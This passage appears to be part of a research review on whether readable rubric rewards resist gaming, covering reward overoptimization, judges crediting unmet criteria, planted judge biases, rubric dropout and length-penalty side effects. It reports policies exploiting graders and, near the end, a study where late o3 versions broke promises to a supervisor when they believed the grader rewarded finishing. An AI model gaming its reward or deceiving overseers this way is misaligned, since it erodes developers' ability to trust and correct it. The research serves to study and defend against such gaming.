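Examining an opaque reward model works best for faults that developers can isolate by changing one thing in a response, such as its length or an expression of doubt. They can often repair such a fault by removing a direction from the model's internal representations or by correcting the labels that caused it. Sycophancy is also easy to detect this way, but nobody has yet removed it cleanly from these models.

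Finding no faults is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen responses and finds no scoring error of a certain kind. If the error affected a share q of all responses, the chance that none of the 10,000 had it would be (1 − q)^10,000. This is still 5% when q is 0.03%, so the test can't confidently rule out an error that affects 3 responses in 10,000.

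An error that rare can still matter, because training can make overrated responses common, as in the earlier example of the flattering phrase. Searching for high-scoring responses, as Christian and colleagues did, is more likely to find such errors than random testing, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove there are none. Christian and colleagues could check every possible response only because they limited responses to a single token.

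## Does an interpretable reward resist being gamed?

Training can lead a policy to sacrifice qualities its rubric leaves out. Theory predicts this for any incomplete reward, and researchers have since measured it in policies trained on rubrics.

### The cost of leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is better, but limited resources force tradeoffs. The designers give an AI system a reward that depends on only some of these attributes. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one and score higher.

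Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising income (a), the quality of people's engagement (b), variety (c) and the community's well-being (d). The total value is a + b + c + d. Users' attention is limited, so a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100. Variety and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only a + b. Suppose the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being but little income or engagement.

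| Stage | a and b | c and d | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

The loss is modest here because c and d can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total value can fall below any level under two conditions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every value u, the achievable states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either unachievable or bad. Diminishing returns, where each attribute matters less the more of it there is, can satisfy the second condition.

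The theorem applies to both readable and opaque rewards, because it depends only on what the reward leaves out. An opaque reward model might leave out less than a readable one, since training on preference data can capture qualities that nobody wrote down.

### Opaque rewards are gamed too

The standard experiment on this problem dates from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let one reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for human annotators. They trained other reward models on its judgments and optimised responses against those. The gold score rose, peaked and then declined, while the score from the model used in training kept going up. When they picked the best of many responses, the gold score followed

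gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the training score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. So in their setting, the penalty protected the policy no better than stopping training earlier would have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers later found a similar rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

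### Getting credit for criteria a response doesn't meet

A policy can game a rubric by getting the judge to credit criteria that its response doesn't meet, or by meeting the criteria with a response that is worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for both.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on about 82.9% of the criteria and the strong judge on about 92.1%.

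Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check. They then calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new successes were false. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as a false success only if the panel was unanimous. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model. It was hard to predict from the judge's agreement rate before training, which was 82.9%.

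Scores on HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by physicians, confirmed that the policy trained with the weak judge had become worse. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, scores were still improving when training ended.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted them by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something the response left unstated. In the remaining 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduces the problem, but a policy can still exploit that judge in the same ways.

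### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The theorem would lead us to expect this if the rubrics rewarded completeness and largely left out the other three qualities.

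The researchers think this is what happened. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should mention but would struggle to list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

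This evidence is only correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding errors. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel's verdict without a rubric comes from opaque language models, which may have been biased against long answers, though the loss of factual correctness is harder to explain by such a bias. In HealthBench's criteria, 76.1% of the weight also rewards including something, so the imbalance isn't just a fault of automatically generated rubrics.

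### Biases planted in a judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they planted one known bias at a time:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a response had a particular feature and 0 if not. They used four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself and a fixed format. They trained a small model on two sets of prompts, one medical and one about following instructions, with a bonus for each feature in turn.

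The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to find during training. The damage could be large. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The policy began exploiting features as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and it began sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers from the start. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both sets of prompts. The preferred words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy was exploiting them by around step 100. A bias that accompanies good answers is also hard to remove without losing useful information, as with sycophancy in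 opaque reward models.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could detect the gaming from training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version detected the gaming in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. The agent did better by comparing responses from early and late in training. Developers could make the same comparison with an opaque reward.

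### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A rubric's separate criteria make some defences easy to build. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria so that their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing at the steps where that criterion is missing.

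Suppose two responses are both 4 points ahead of the average response to a prompt. One owes its lead to a single criterion with a weight of 4, and the other to four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the variance of a response's lead is

f × (1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions)

With f = 0.5, this is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the first response and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the second. Their average leads are equal, but the policy gets a noisier signal from the response that depends on one criterion, which should make it slower to learn such tricks. The researchers offer this explanation only as an intuition.

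GPT-4o-mini scored the policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, checked their quality on new prompts. When training used every criterion, the usual pattern appeared. On medical prompts, the score from Sonnet peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The table gives the Sonnet scores for policies with 8 billion parameters, with late averages covering steps 400 to 600.

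| Subject | Criteria used at each step | Peak | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted. The peaks hardly differed, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropping criteria. Recognising that moment requires a better measure than the training judge, and dropping criteria is more useful to a developer who lacks one. For the smallest policy on medical prompts, however, dropping half the criteria made no difference to the late average.

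Rubrics often state the same requirement several times in different words. If three criteria overlap, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which removes the whole requirement half the time, and this worked better. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished responses worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

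### When one repair causes another fault

Developers who find that a policy is exploiting length can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can push the policy towards a different fault. They trained a small Llama model against the opaque reward model Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, using

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

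One experiment compared training without a penalty (λ = 0) and with penalties of 4 and 8, running each setting four times. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

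The likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, and this reward model already scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. The penalty strengthened the policy's incentive to drop hedges. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come directly from the shorter answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this kind of failure, even if the testers know the true quality of every response, because the trained policy also depends on the policy it started from. They construct four cases with identical test results, in which the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the policy to another bias, or does harm by removing too much. Developers can tell these outcomes apart by training one policy with the correction and one without, then measuring other faults as well as the one the correction targets.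 Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to do this.

The proof applies to any reward that is a single number, including a rubric score. So a developer can read a rubric, find a criterion that encourages padding and lower its weight, but they still have to check what the policy does next.

### Finding and fixing the exploit

Even so, developers can often trace an exploit in a readable reward to a particular criterion, or to a missing one, and revise the reward. Where an opaque score would have shown only a total, Mahmoud and colleagues could break down their policy's false gains by criterion, and they found the lopsided weights by sorting the rubrics' contents.

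*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives a simple example of repairing a reward. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a checklist for each user instruction and rewarded responses for meeting it. In early experiments, the policy sometimes produced an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone.

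Developers can also look for exploits before training. The program in *Rubric Armor* writes bad responses that earn full marks under a rubric. It accepts a revision of the rubric only if the bad response then loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. To test the effect, the researchers trained three small policies on rubrics from five methods and scored each policy on five measures. The repaired rubrics did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For the smallest policy, they raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 15.6% to 24.3% after adjusting for length. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt raised it only to 18.2%.

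The program repaired rubrics much better when it attacked them with a concrete bad response than when it only described their possible weaknesses. Rubrics revised from descriptions alone picked the better of two responses only 1.6 percentage points more often than unrevised ones, compared with a gain of 7 points for the full method. The training results are only indirect evidence against gaming, because the researchers didn't track how quality changed as training continued.

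Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also support repeated repair in theory. In their recommendation example, rewarding a and b was right at first, because both were scarce and a little more of either added a lot of value. It became wrong once all four attributes reached 5. If the designers can check the system regularly and change the reward, they can stop at that point, with a total value of 20. More generally, they should reward whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources used.

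This guarantee holds only if the designers know which attributes matter most at each stage, the system changes the world slowly compared with their checks, and it doesn't waste resources. If the system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in income, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. A rubric makes the reward easier to change, but developers still have to work out what to change it to. Developers can also correct some faults in opaque reward models, as Fein and colleagues showed by removing the hedging bias.

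### Does gaming prove bad design?

When companies defend secret formulas, Rudin replies that a score people can game probably measures the wrong thing. Her diagnosis is correct, as the medical rubrics did measure something other than good answers. But her reply also suggests that careful designers could measure the right thing, which is much less plausible for open-ended writing than for credit scoring.

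*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a mismatch between a reward and its designers' goals as more than a design error. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare rewards to contracts. People routinely sign contracts that don't cover every situation, because thinking through and drafting all the terms would cost too much. Some leave gaps on purpose and expect a court to fill them later, when more is known. A perfect reward is usually out of reach for similar reasons, so the paper argues that researchers should design for a mismatch that will never fully go away.

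Keeping the reward's criteria secret doesn't solve the problem either. Hiding a credit formula may stop borrowers from gaming it, because they can't submit thousands of trial applications. But a policy in training gets a score for every response it produces. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learned to exploit rubrics that never appeared in their prompts.

A policy might still use information about its reward if it had any. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the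 reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In both cases the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, so a model trying to please its developers would have shown the reverse pattern. In tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's choices also matched the grader's preference more often as training went on.

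The experiment didn't compare readable rewards with opaque ones, and the researchers caution that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested. But it suggests a risk in publishing a rubric. If the text ends up in a later model's training data, that model could learn what its grader rewards. Publishing the rubric would let outsiders find faults in it, but developers can get much of that benefit by showing it to auditors privately.

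### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared readable and opaque rewards directly. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used it to generate two responses to each of many real user prompts. They then used each reward to pick the better response in each pair, and trained a separate policy on each set of choices. The table shows scores on two tests of how well a model follows detailed instructions, including both strict and lenient scores for IFEval.

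| Reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, lenient | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |

Checklists came first in all three columns of the table, and the checklist reward was the only one that improved the policy on all five tests in the study. However, Skywork did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval. The tests in the table contain many explicit requirements, which are easy to turn into checklist items, whereas AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness. OpenAI's comparison of written rules with human safety labels produced similarly mixed results.

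The comparison with Skywork and ArmoRM is also uneven, because the checklist judge had 72 billion parameters, rated every item 25 times and had help from small programs that checked requirements such as the number of commas. The last row tests the checklist's contribution more fairly, because the same judge rated each response 25 times without one. The policy trained on those ratings scored 8 points lower on InFoBench than the one trained with checklists, and did worse than the original model in every column. Splitting an instruction into separate requirements therefore seems to improve the judge's decisions, although the programs may account for part of the difference.

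None of this shows that checklists are harder to game. The researchers trained each policy on a fixed collection of responses, so it couldn't generate new ones during training and learn to produce the kinds that the reward scores too highly. To compare resistance to gaming, they would have to train one policy against a checklist and another against an opaque model fitted to the same judgments, with both generating new responses throughout training, and track the quality of those responses with an independent measure until quality began to fall.
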